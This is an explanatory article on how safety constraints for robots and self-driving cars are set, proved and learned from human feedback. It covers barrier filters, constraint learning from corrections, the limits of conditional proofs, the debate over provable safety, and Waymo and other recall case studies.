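Users can also help set the numbers. In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used a person's judgments to tune the safety filter of a four-legged robot, the Unitree A1. The robot had to walk to a goal between obstacles it located with cameras.

The filter strengthens the usual barrier condition, ḣ ≥ −γh, with extra margins:

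ḣ ≥ −γh + φ‖g‖² + a + b‖u‖

Here h is the clearance from an obstacle, adjusted for the direction the robot faces. The command u consists of forward speed and turning rate, and g is how strongly the command affects h. The φ term allows for the legs not following the command exactly. The a and b terms allow for errors in the measured positions of obstacles, and the b term grows with the size of the command.

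Cosner and colleagues prove that if a and b are large enough for the worst measurement error, h can fall below zero only by a limited amount, which depends on how poorly the legs follow commands. For one choice of γ and φ, they estimated that the proof requires a = 0.065 and b = 0.485. With these settings, the simulated robot stayed safe but got stuck before reaching the goal. A large b penalizes every command, including a turn that would take the robot around an obstacle, which probably explains why it got stuck.

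The researchers then let a user tune all four numbers. In each round, the robot tried three settings, and the user said which runs were better and labeled each one safe or unsafe. The software used both kinds of answer to estimate a single satisfaction score for every setting. Settings with scores below a threshold counted as unsafe. The software chose the next settings only from those whose estimated score was at least half a standard deviation above the threshold.

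This made unsafe trials less common but did not rule them out. Cosner and colleagues accepted some unsafe trials because the filter was always active and kept some margin, so they regarded a run labeled unsafe as undesirable rather than catastrophic.

The user completed 30 rounds in simulation, seven indoors on the real robot and three outdoors on grass, for a total of 120 trials. The last column of the table, calculated from the formula, gives the value of h at which a robot walking straight toward an obstacle has to stop.

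| Settings | γ | φ | a | b | h when stopping head-on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.28 |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| Preferred indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Preferred outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

With the preferred settings, the robot passed between the obstacles in all three environments. Safety violations during the search in simulation were minor. The final settings also worked with other arrangements of obstacles.

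In simulation, the user's preferences cut one margin, b, by 97 percent but raised another, a, to almost eight times its worst-case value, and the robot stopped slightly earlier when walking straight at an obstacle. By the outdoor trials, the robot could get much closer to obstacles. The worst-case proof no longer applied to any of the preferred settings, because b was far below the value it requires.

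However, the user could not have kept the proof, because the software searched values of b only from 0 to 0.05, and the proof required 0.485. The engineers gave up the guarantee when they set that range, and the user's answers only determined what replaced it. This was reasonable for a small robot moving at no more than 0.3 m/s, but the designer of a heavier machine would need to make that decision openly and have other evidence of safety.

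The tests also covered only some of the errors that the margins were meant for. In simulation, the researchers shifted the measured position of every obstacle by 0.1 m in the same direction. On the real robot, they tested only the errors that the cameras happened to produce. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 runs, a person who watches 120 runs has an 89 percent chance of never seeing it.

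*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) describes a less risky way for people to adjust a barrier filter. An operator flies a drone with a hand controller that pushes back when a command would break the filter's condition. The operator then replays the flight and marks, at a few moments, how strong the push should have been. Software fills in the values between those moments and adjusts the filter to match. An operator could ask for early, firm warnings near pedestrians and weaker ones near walls.

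The learning method changes when and how strongly the controller pushes, but does not change how the safe set is defined. The filter never overrides the operator, so it acts as a warning rather than a hard constraint. A badly trained filter could fail to warn the operator in time, but it could not steer the drone into a wall.

### Learning a limit from corrections

Some limits are hard to write down. A robot that carries a tray through a restaurant must not spill anything, but the speeds and angles that cause a spill depend on what is on the tray. Diners may also disagree about how close the robot can come to them. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reverse the usual arrangement by keeping the objective fixed and learning the constraint.

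Their MPC planner accepts plans for which

φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θ_rφ_r ≤ 0

Engineers choose the features φ, such as functions of the robot's position, and the software learns the weights θ. The software starts with a wide range of possible weights, and the robot tries one set from that range while a person watches. If the robot seems likely to get into trouble, the person nudges it in a better direction. The software uses only the direction of the nudge, not its strength.

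Suppose a robot has to learn how far to stay from a wall, and the right distance is between 0 and 2 m. It tries 1 m. If a person nudges it away from the wall, the software discards every value below 1 m, and the robot tries 1.5 m. If the person then nudges it toward the wall, the software discards every value above 1.5 m. These two corrections reduce the width of the range from 2 m to 0.5 m.

With several weights, each correction rules out the remaining combinations on one side of a flat boundary. The software assumes that people's corrections, on average, lower the sum of the robot's cost and a penalty that rises steeply near the person's own safety limit, so it discards any weights for which the correction would have raised that sum. It also assumes that people step in before the robot breaks their limit, so it discards weights under which the current plan would already be unsafe.

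The robot always tries the center of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the remaining set. Every cut passes through that point, so each correction removes at least 1/r of the set's volume, where r is the number of weights. The guaranteed reduction is half with two weights but only 5 percent with 20, so a more flexible constraint may take many more corrections to learn.

Xie and colleagues prove that the method finds acceptable weights within a fixed number of corrections if its assumptions hold and the starting range contains the answer. If the range doesn't contain it, the estimate moves to the edge of the range, and the software can detect this. In a simulated task with two weights, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, compared with 240 for a method that also used the strength of each correction.

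Fifteen people from Arizona State University then tried it. In two computer games, they taught a drone to fly through a gate and a robot arm to reach through a slot, with ten attempts each per game. They also had five attempts at teaching a real robot arm to pour water into a sink as it moved past. They taught this arm by pushing it.

| Task | Successful attempts | Average corrections when successful |
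|---|---|---|
| Drone through a gate | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Simulated arm through a slot | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm pouring water | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are good results for people who were new to the system, most of whom had never operated a robot. They also come from real people, unlike the evidence in most of the preference-learning studies of vehicles. An attempt at the drone game succeeded only if the drone then passed through the gate six times in a row.

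The main cause of failure was people pushing the wrong way. In one drone attempt, a participant pressed "up" by mistake at the start and couldn't correct the drone's path afterward. In the wall example, a mistaken nudge toward the wall at 1 m would discard every value above 1 m, including the right one if it was 1.3 m. Later corrections can only shrink the range further. Xie and colleagues suggest making the cuts less strict or screening out likely mistakes, but leave both for future work.

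The learned limit could also be incomplete even when the attempt succeeded. All the drone's targets were higher than the gate, so the drone was always climbing and people mostly corrected it near the top edge. The constraint averaged over the attempts matched that edge but did not cover the bottom one. Xie and colleagues say the drone would fail if someone placed a new target below the gate. It would hit the frame even though the planner satisfied the learned constraint.

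### Inferring limits from demonstrations

Demonstrations have the same problem to a greater degree, because skilled people rarely show what they are avoiding. Xie and colleagues note in their review of earlier work that the task is hard to treat as a simple classification of safe and unsafe behavior, because few demonstrations contain unsafe examples.

One solution is to create the missing unsafe examples from the objective. Suppose a delivery robot's objective is to take the shortest path, and a person guiding it takes a 12 m path around part of a hall instead of a 10 m path straight across. If the person was trying to do the task well, the shorter path must have broken some limit. The software can label that path unsafe and look for the smallest or most likely set of forbidden places that would explain the detours.

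Other methods that Xie and colleagues review use only the safe demonstrations. Some estimate the probability of each possible constraint, given what people did. Another treats only demonstrated behaviors and blends of them as safe, which is cautious but can rule out a good action that nobody demonstrated. Most of these methods have to recalculate the robot's best behavior many times while learning, so they are too slow to respond to a person during a task.

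The detour method depends heavily on having the right objective. The person in the hall may have gone around a wet patch, or may have preferred the smoother floor by the wall. If the objective leaves out smoothness, the software will treat a mild preference as a prohibition, and the robot will not cross the hall even in an emergency. Software that learns only an objective could make the opposite mistake and attribute the detour to a moderate dislike of wet floors, which a large enough saving in time would outweigh.

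More demonstrations can help distinguish a hard limit from a preference, particularly ones where obeying the limit makes the task slower or harder. If people always take the detour, even when it adds 50 m, a hard limit becomes the better explanation. But people differ, and Menner and colleagues' four drivers kept different distances from other vehicles. A designer who learns a limit from several people therefore has to decide whose distance to use.

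### Which numbers users can judge

People are good at noticing some mistakes in a limit. If a margin is too large, they see the robot get stuck, the factory arm stop for no reason, or the car leave a gap that other drivers keep filling. They can also recognize a spill or an uncomfortably close pass that engineers have not managed to describe in a formula.

Passengers have much less evidence that a margin is too small than that it is too large. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at about one per million hours of human driving. Someone who drives for an hour a day would take more than 2,700 years to reach a million hours. A passenger who has followed other cars at 15 m for years without trouble might reasonably feel that 25.7 m is excessive, but the car ahead may never have braked at 8 m/s² in those years. Asking more passengers doesn't solve this if they are all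 judging ordinary drives.

Engineers can use evidence that passengers don't have, such as crash records, brake tests and measurements on wet roads. They can also write down their assumptions, which lets others dispute and change them. But they may copy a value from a dry test track, overlook a scenario or choose margins so large that somebody later reduces them to get the machine moving.

A practical division is to let engineers or regulators set a minimum margin and let users choose anything above it. In a production car with selectable driving styles, a passenger could ask for a following distance of 35 m instead of 25.7 m, but not for 15.0 m. People's corrections could also add limits that the engineers missed, as long as they couldn't remove existing ones.

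A fixed minimum would have left Cosner and colleagues' robot stuck, so in a case like theirs the engineers would have to reduce the uncertainty that makes the margin necessary. The proof requires a value of b proportional to the largest error in an obstacle's measured position. That error would have to be about 32 times smaller to justify the value of 0.015 that the user preferred in simulation. Better cameras alone might not achieve this, but a less conservative estimate of b could also help, because Cosner and colleagues' method assumes the worst case everywhere the robot might go.

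## What the safety guarantee covers and what it depends on

After someone has chosen the numerical limits, a proof can show that a controller will stay within them. The proofs for model predictive control, barrier functions and following-distance rules differ in detail, but they all support an if-then statement, which for a vehicle or robot is roughly as follows.

If

- the machine starts in its safe set,
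- model error stays within the bound the designer assumed,
- sensing error stays within its own bound,
- other people and vehicles behave as assumed,
- the solver or the fallback returns a command in time, and
- the constraint describes the harm that people want to avoid,

then the harm does not occur.

The last condition cannot be proved mathematically. A theorem can establish that a number called the gap stays above zero, but people have to judge whether this means that nobody gets hurt. If any condition is false, the guarantee no longer applies, though harm may not follow. For example, a car with worn brakes is in no danger on an empty road.

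### A dry-road safe set on a wet road

Suppose a designer computes the braking car's safe set for braking at 6 m/s², but rain has reduced what the road allows to 4 m/s². At 15 m/s, the car reaches the boundary of its safe set at a gap of 18.75 m, and the safety filter commands full braking, as designed. The car reaches the stopped vehicle at

√(15² − 2 × 4 × 18.75) = √75 ≈ 8.7 m/s

It would have needed 28.1 m to stop. All the other conditions hold in this example, and the software has no bugs.

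Small errors also matter at the boundary. If the brakes deliver 5 percent less deceleration than the designer assumed, the car still hits the vehicle at about 3.4 m/s, or 22 percent of its original speed. The car can measure the shortfall as soon as it brakes hard, but by then it has no spare distance to make up for it.

Braking earlier helps. The barrier filter with γ = 1 starts to brake at a gap of 33.75 m. But on the wet road, after about 1.4 seconds, it commands more braking than the tires can provide, and the car hits the vehicle at about 3.8 m/s.

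### Checking the conditions before and during operation

The starting condition is the easiest to check. Hasuo explains that an RSS safety condition may use only current values, such as the gap and speeds, so that software can evaluate it immediately. Before operation, engineers prove that a safe response exists from every state that meets the condition. During operation, the software checks the condition before taking control and again after any sudden change. A van that cuts in can put the car outside its safe set, and the theorem then does not apply until the gap recovers.

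Model error takes much more testing, and accurate predictions on average are not enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of learned models that predict the consequences of actions, concludes that a model's safety cannot be inferred from its predictive accuracy alone. Errors elsewhere, such as in sensing or in carrying out a command, can also lead to unsafe decisions. The bound also has to cover the machine in its present condition. The simulated quadrotor broke its altitude limit in every episode after its weight increased by 5 percent.

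*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examines this problem for the RSS following distance. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported the work. The paper lists many reasons why a car might brake less well than expected, including overheated or wet brakes, cold or worn tires, a downhill slope and a tight curve that uses up grip. Two cars on the same road can also have different grip if one follows a cleared tire track and the other is on the ice beside it.

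Designing for the worst case everywhere would make the car almost unusable. Koopman and colleagues calculated the distances below for two cars at 25 m/s (1 g is about 9.8 m/s²).

| Braking available to the rear car | Braking of the car ahead | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6–1.0 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 40.5 m |
| 0.3–0.4 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 100.1 m |
| 0.05–0.1 g | 0.7–1.0 g | 695.3 m |

Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or an icy hill, and proving a safe distance for each. Before operation, engineers can test the worst case of each region with a real vehicle. During operation, the software chooses a region using weather data, maps and its own measurements. The car also occasionally applies its brakes to check that they still work as expected. A light test can reveal a fault in the brakes but not how much grip the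 tires will have in an emergency stop. The remaining uncertainty is whether the software has chosen the right region, and a cautious rule helps with this. Near freezing, for example, the software can treat a bridge as icy before it has detected any ice.

Engineers can measure sensing errors in advance and use several sensors to catch faults during a drive. But Koopman and colleagues point out that there is always some chance of a run of bad readings. Averaging enough samples to make such failures rarer than one in a billion hours could take longer than a vehicle has to react.

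The sensors' limited range is another problem. Smaili and Berkane (2025) point out in *Perception-Limited Smooth Safety Filtering* that standard barrier filters assume the software knows the safety function h everywhere. They designed filters that start to act only when h falls below a threshold representing the sensing range, and proved that the system still stays in its safe set. But their proof places no limit on the size of a command, and a real car can brake only so hard. If fog hides everything beyond 50 m, the braking car can travel at no more than about 24.5 m/s if it has to stop for a stationary vehicle, even if it reacts instantly.

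Of the conditions the safety guarantee depends on, the designer has the least control over other people's behavior. Hasuo states that ensuring future safety is impossible without assumptions about other vehicles. Before operation, engineers can compare their assumptions with traffic data. Koopman and colleagues list events that would still violate them, such as a boulder that stops the car ahead almost instantly, or a car that swerves away to reveal a much slower one. During operation, the software can check for warning signs, such as a ball rolling into the street, and slow the car in case a child follows.

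Timing is partly an ordinary software engineering problem. *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, an online essay, notes that engineers already have verified operating-system kernels with firm limits on their running time. An optimizer running on such a kernel can still need an unpredictable number of iterations, so designers can instead bound the fallback's running time and use a timer to start it. The fallback must also obey the planner's motion limits, but the one in Mo and colleagues' simulated car did not.

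Even when a constraint is a simple formula, satisfying it may not prevent harm. Koopman and colleagues found that the original RSS distance formula compares where two cars stop, so it can miss a collision that happens before they stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, the front car brakes at 4 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after half a second. The rear car would stop in less distance, so the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. But the rear car gains 1 m on the front car before their speeds match, so it would hit the front car if it started 0.5 m behind. Koopman and colleagues added a term for such cases, which arise only when the rear car brakes harder than the front car.

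Engineers found this error by simulating the formula. A car that used it could not have detected the error by checking the formula again. To find a missing or mistaken constraint, people have to compare what happened with what they wanted, using simulations, recorded drives and reports from passengers and bystanders.

### Pressure toward the boundary

None of the six conditions involves the objective, so learning it from preferences does not invalidate the proof. But the learned objective affects how much harm results when a condition is false.

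On the wet road, two cars with the same safe set and the same proof can have different outcomes because their passengers have different preferences. One passenger prefers gentle stops, so the car brakes at 2 m/s² from 60 m away and stops with 3.75 m to spare, without needing the grip lost to the rain. The other cares mostly about speed, so the car holds 15 m/s until the filter intervenes at 18.75 m and then crashes at 8.7 m/s. In Mo and colleagues' simulations, the car also came much closer to collisions with weights learned from a passenger who cared only about speed.

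Optimization can also make a planner more likely to act on an error in a constraint. Suppose a planner considers 100 unsafe trajectories that all score better than the safe ones, and its collision check wrongly passes each with a probability of 0.1 percent. If the errors are independent, there is a 9.5 percent chance that the check passes at least one, and the planner will then choose an unsafe trajectory. If the planner proposed only one unsafe trajectory, the chance would be 0.1 percent.

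A designer can respond by adding a margin, or by using a weight that learning cannot change to penalize plans that come close to a limit. The designer should also repeat the safety tests after the objective changes, because tests with the gentle passenger's weights would reveal almost nothing about how the car behaves at the limit.

### When the objective leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of what happens when an objective omits something that people value. The model describes the world by L attributes. People want more of all of them, but a robot's objective includes only some. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value.

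Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimization settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That state would score higher, so the optimization would not have settled.

This may not be an overall loss, because the attributes in the objective have risen. A second theorem gives two conditions under which it is an overall loss. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any chosen level of value. The second is that the minimum of an omitted attribute is low enough. If both hold, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually leaves people below the chosen level.

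Neth objects to this condition on two grounds in *Against Proxy Optimization*. The condition excludes cases in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although an incomplete objective can do harm there too. The theorem also shows a loss only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough. Neth proposes a simpler condition, that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than the present one. When this condition holds, full optimization makes things worse than they are now.

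In an example from Neth, two attributes, x and y, cannot fall below zero and must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. People value their total, x + y. For a delivery robot, x might be its pace and y the room it leaves for pedestrians. Starting from x = y = 3, a robot that maximizes only x ends with x at about 4.25 and y at zero, so the total falls from 6 to about 4.25. Starting from x = y = 2, the total rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because y cannot fall below zero.

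Adding a hard lower limit on y to the same example changes the outcome.

| Lower limit on y | Final x | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 6.00 |

The best possible total is 6.64, so a well-chosen limit recovers almost all of the lost value. But the robot always ends exactly at the limit, so pedestrians get the least room the engineers allowed. If the engineers measure that room wrongly, the robot will not add any extra to compensate.

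Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell similarly prove that any gain a robot makes is real if it keeps every attribute omitted from its objective at its starting value and the objective correctly values the rest. They acknowledge that keeping the omitted attributes fixed is hard, because these attributes are presumably numerous and unknown. Engineers can write a constraint only for a quantity they have thought of and can measure.

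Another remedy is to let people change the objective as the robot works. Without further assumptions, the safest choice is to switch the robot off immediately, because the robot might destroy something valuable for a tiny gain. But if it never wastes resources and its objective covers the attributes that matter most at the moment, small enough steps always help. People then have to update the objective before the robot has gone too far. Passengers can correct the objective for comfort by giving feedback over many drives, but such feedback comes too late to prevent a collision.

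These theorems describe the end result of continued optimization, whereas a vehicle's planner plans only seconds ahead and often cannot change much in that time. They are still a useful warning about what to expect from strong optimization. The controller for three masses similarly used far more force when its objective did not include force.

### What trials without failures show

When engineers cannot prove that the conditions hold, they can test the whole system and count failures. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. This is 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so after n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

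Nakamura and colleagues' robot arm made 60 attempts with its best filter without spilling any candy. If those attempts were independent, the true spill rate could still be as high as 5 percent. By the same reasoning, Mo and colleagues' 3,492 simulated episodes without a collision mean that the true collision rate could be as high as about 0.09 percent per episode. If each episode lasted one minute, that would be one collision in every 19 hours of driving.

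Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at about one fatal accident per million hours of driving. Showing that a car does no worse would take 3 million hours without a fatal accident, which a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night would need more than three years to complete. As with Kushwaha and Biron's certificates, a software update or a newly learned objective would require new trials, and trials on dry summer roads provide no evidence about driving on ice.

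### Certifying a margin while the machine runs

Engineers can test one condition instead of the whole system. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, October 2026) describes a barrier filter that learns from its own operation how large a margin for model error it needs.

The filter starts with a large margin that the designer knows is safe and keeps a list of smaller candidates. After each step, it compares the actual value of h with the predicted value. If the actual value is lower by more than a candidate margin, that candidate was too small for the step.

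Each candidate margin has an evidence score that starts at 1. In one of the paper's examples, the aim is to show that a candidate is too small less than 10 percent of the time. The software multiplies the score by 1.05 after each step on which the margin was large enough and by 0.55 after each step on which it was too small, so one bad step cancels the gain from about 12 good ones. The software certifies the candidate when the score reaches 20, which takes at least 62 steps.

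The software can check this score after every step. If the margin were too small at least 10 percent of the time, the score would not be expected to grow, and the probability of it ever reaching 20 would be at most 5 percent. With an ordinary statistical test, checking after every step and stopping as soon as the result looks favorable would raise the chance of a false result.

A certificate shows only that the risk was low enough at some point in the past. To use the margin now, the filter adds an allowance for how much the risk may have grown since then and returns to the large margin if the total is too high. The final guarantee is again conditional on the designer knowing both a margin that is always safe and always leaves a permitted command, and a bound on how quickly the risk can grow.

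Trakas and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a maze, where the risk that a margin was too small was allowed to reach 30 percent per step. None of their versions exceeded this limit in 200 runs, so by the 3/n rule the upper bound on the rate of exceeding it is 1.5 percent. Two existing methods, which aim to control only the average risk over time, exceeded the limit in 65.5 and 99.5 percent of runs.

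With one setting, the least cautious version cut the average margin by 48 percent and the average time to finish from 54.4 to 51.3 seconds, but h fell faster than the barrier condition allows on 7.4 percent of steps, compared with none for the large fixed margin. The robot did not necessarily hit something on those steps, since h can fall too fast and still stay positive. The paper also gives an upper bound on the probability of leaving the safe set at any time during a run. With this setting, the bound reaches 100 percent only five steps after the earliest possible certificate. The actual risk was probably much lower, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee over a whole run.

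A vehicle would need a far smaller risk per step, and certifying a smaller risk takes more data. Certifying a risk of one in a million with 95 percent confidence takes at least 3 million good steps, or more than 80 hours at ten steps per second. The designer's bound on how the risk changes must also hold throughout that time, even if the weather changes.

### The dispute over provable safety

Researchers disagree about how far to rely on such conditional proofs, both for vehicles and for AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) sets out an ambitious approach in which a system would come with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that shows the system meets the specification according to the model. The model need not be complete, but it should cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and preferably overestimate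 them. *Provably Safe AI*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, goes further, arguing that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as drugs without such bounds are.

*Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars* makes a more modest case for cars. It proposes building on a verified kernel, using standard reliability engineering to estimate how often the sensors fail, and having simple verified code block any command from a neural network that would break the RSS rules. The essay accepts that the result depends on the sensors and on other drivers. Like RSS, it defines safety as not causing crashes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can apply to only some parts of a system. A learned planner whose commands pass through a verified filter would be one such system.

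Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols with fully specified rules, and the physical world rarely fits that description. For example, engineers used formal verification on software for the Perseverance Mars lander, but this did not prove that the landing would succeed. Dickson adds that someone would have to keep inspecting a machine to confirm that it still matches the one in the proof. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but denies that this can replace other work on AI safety.

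Martinez Suñe replies to Dickson that the approach does not require a failure rate of zero. The specification can include a probability of harm, which the proof then bounds. This answers the charge that the approach's supporters expect perfection, but the bound still depends on the model. In the wet-road example, if a designer assigned a 99 percent probability to braking of at least 6 m/s², the calculation would be valid, but the car would still crash whenever it reached the boundary in the rain.

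For following distance, supporters are right that a useful proof is possible, since a short calculation rules out a whole class of planning errors. But much of the remaining risk lies in the assumptions, as critics argue. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online post defending the approach, ridicules the idea that a model could safely overestimate every danger and still be useful. The 695 m gap on ice shows how difficult that is, though dividing road conditions into regions reduces the distance to 40.5 m on good pavement.

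Monitoring a system while it runs is useful when the guarantee is conditional, because the car can then detect that the road now allows braking at only 4 m/s² instead of 6, ideally while it still has 28 m to stop. The same commenter approves of monitoring but says it would be pointless if people really had a guarantee, which would be true only if the guarantee were unconditional.

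## Specification gaps in vehicles and robots in service

A specification gap is a difference between what the written constraints and objective specify and what people need from the vehicle. Some of these gaps became apparent only on public roads.

The best public evidence of specification gaps comes from regulators and crash investigators. In the United States, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The report describes the defect, how the company found it and the remedy. For a robotaxi, the remedy is usually a software update, so a recalled vehicle seldom has to go to a garage.

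These reports are short and written by the companies themselves. Companies rarely publish their planners, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a car was running MPC or ranking candidate trajectories, or whether the faulty part was written by engineers or learned. The cases below are therefore evidence about specifications rather than about MPC or preference learning as methods.

| Case | What was wrong in the specification | Reported harm |
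|---|---|---|
| Waymo and a utility pole, 2024 | The cost of hitting an object was too low | Damage to the car |
| Waymo and school buses, 2025–26 | One rule wrongly outranked another | Traffic violations, no collisions in the recall report |
| Waymo and closed freeway lanes, 2026 | The rules for closures were incomplete and ranked too low | Entries into work zones, no collisions or injuries in the autumn events |
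| Uber's test car, 2018 | Limits delayed and weakened emergency braking | One death |
| Cruise robotaxi, 2023 | The fallback moved the car when it should have stayed still | A pedestrian dragged under the car |
| Tesla's rolling stops, 2022 | A style setting allowed the car to break a traffic rule | No crashes known to Tesla |

### A utility pole with a low damage score

On May 21, 2024, an empty Waymo robotaxi was pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Waymo's report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), lists four conditions that together could lead to such a collision:

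- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the software steer away.

The report doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting an object would cause. A planner needs an estimate like this because braking hard for a plastic bag can be more dangerous than driving over it.

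Suppose a planner adds the damage score to a trajectory's other penalties, and those other penalties are 3 points higher for stopping clear of the pole than for stopping where it stands, because the car would block more of the alley. The planner stays clear if the pole's damage score is 1,000 but drives into the pole if the score is 2. In both cases, the optimizer has found the trajectory with the lowest total. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't said that its planner adds penalties this way.

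The fourth condition may explain why testing missed the error. If a parked car or a trash bin stood beside a pole, the software would avoid the pole by avoiding that object. A test car could pass many poles safely without anyone learning that the software gave too little weight to poles.

Waymo updated its software to improve the response to poles and similar permanent objects, and updated its map to add hard road edges between such objects and the drivable surface. A road edge works like a hard constraint, but it protects only the poles that Waymo's mapmakers know about. The software update also covers unmapped poles, such as newly installed ones, though it is still limited to one class of objects. The report has no information on whether Waymo checked for other objects with scores that were too low.

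The recall covered 672 vehicles, which was Waymo's entire fleet according to ABC News' *Waymo recalls more than 600 self-driving vehicles for software, map updates*. Waymo said all of them had the defect. Every car that runs the same software has the same specification gap, whereas a mechanical defect might affect only one batch of parts. The shared software also made the repair quick. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2024), Waymo had repaired every affected vehicle by June 6, sixteen days after the collision.

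### Two rules about buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped while children get on or off. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after media reports that one of its autonomous vehicles had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

Waymo's engineers traced one cause that month. The company explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its software includes features that keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. While a car was stopped for a school bus, the software could calculate that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car forward to clear the way, overriding the rule that protects children by keeping cars stopped while a school bus has its lights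 flashing or its stop arm out.

In a rulebook, engineers would fix this by ranking staying stopped above keeping out of the way. But the ranking was only part of the problem, because earlier software had the features for priority vehicles and did not behave this way. The behavior appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software then predicted more often that the car was blocking a bus, which brought the two rules into conflict. Engineers who had tested the rules with the old predictions might have found nothing wrong. Tests therefore need to be repeated after a change to the predictions, as well as after a change to the objective or the limits.

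The recall report doesn't mention Waymo's separate validation layer, so an outsider can't tell whether that layer lacked a rule about school buses, ranked the rules in the same way, or wasn't yet in use.

Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, 2025. The new software no longer prioritizes keeping out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. It also includes other improvements around school buses, which the report doesn't describe. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behavior and no collisions.

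The main change resolved a conflict between two rules, so it couldn't prevent violations with other causes. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations office, told Waymo that the Austin school district had documented 19 illegal passes and asked the company to stop driving during student pickup and drop-off. Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

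An incident on January 12, 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus on the other side of the road. The software then prompted a remote worker in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did.

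This time the car had stopped correctly, but one mistaken answer allowed it to proceed. A designer could require a second person to confirm the answer, or keep the car stopped while its own cameras detect an extended stop arm. The second option would leave the car stuck if the cameras mistook something else for a stop arm, and remote help exists to resolve such situations. The NTSB was still investigating in September 2026.

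On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the 2025 recall fix was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agency acted because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). This suggests that later changes may have helped, but violations could have gone uncited if no camera or police officer recorded them.

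### Closed freeway lanes

In April 2026, Waymo's cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps and into planned freeway construction zones, once on April 11 and five times on April 19. On May 18, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones and into lanes with active construction. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software failed to recognize the construction zone, wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

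As an example of the second cause, suppose a ladder falls from a truck ahead and cones close off the next lane. The closed lane may be the emptiest part of the road, so a planner that rewards distance from other vehicles will score it well. If the penalty for entering that lane is smaller than the penalty for passing close to the ladder, the planner will drive between the cones even when it could brake in its own lane. Treating the closed lane as a hard constraint would prevent this, but it would also rule out entering the lane when it is empty to avoid a serious crash. A ranked limit would allow that exception while still ranking braking well above entering the closed lane.

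Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips and changed the software on 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the detection of construction zones, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made more remote help available. The changes applied to construction zones in general rather than only to the places where the cars had made errors. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

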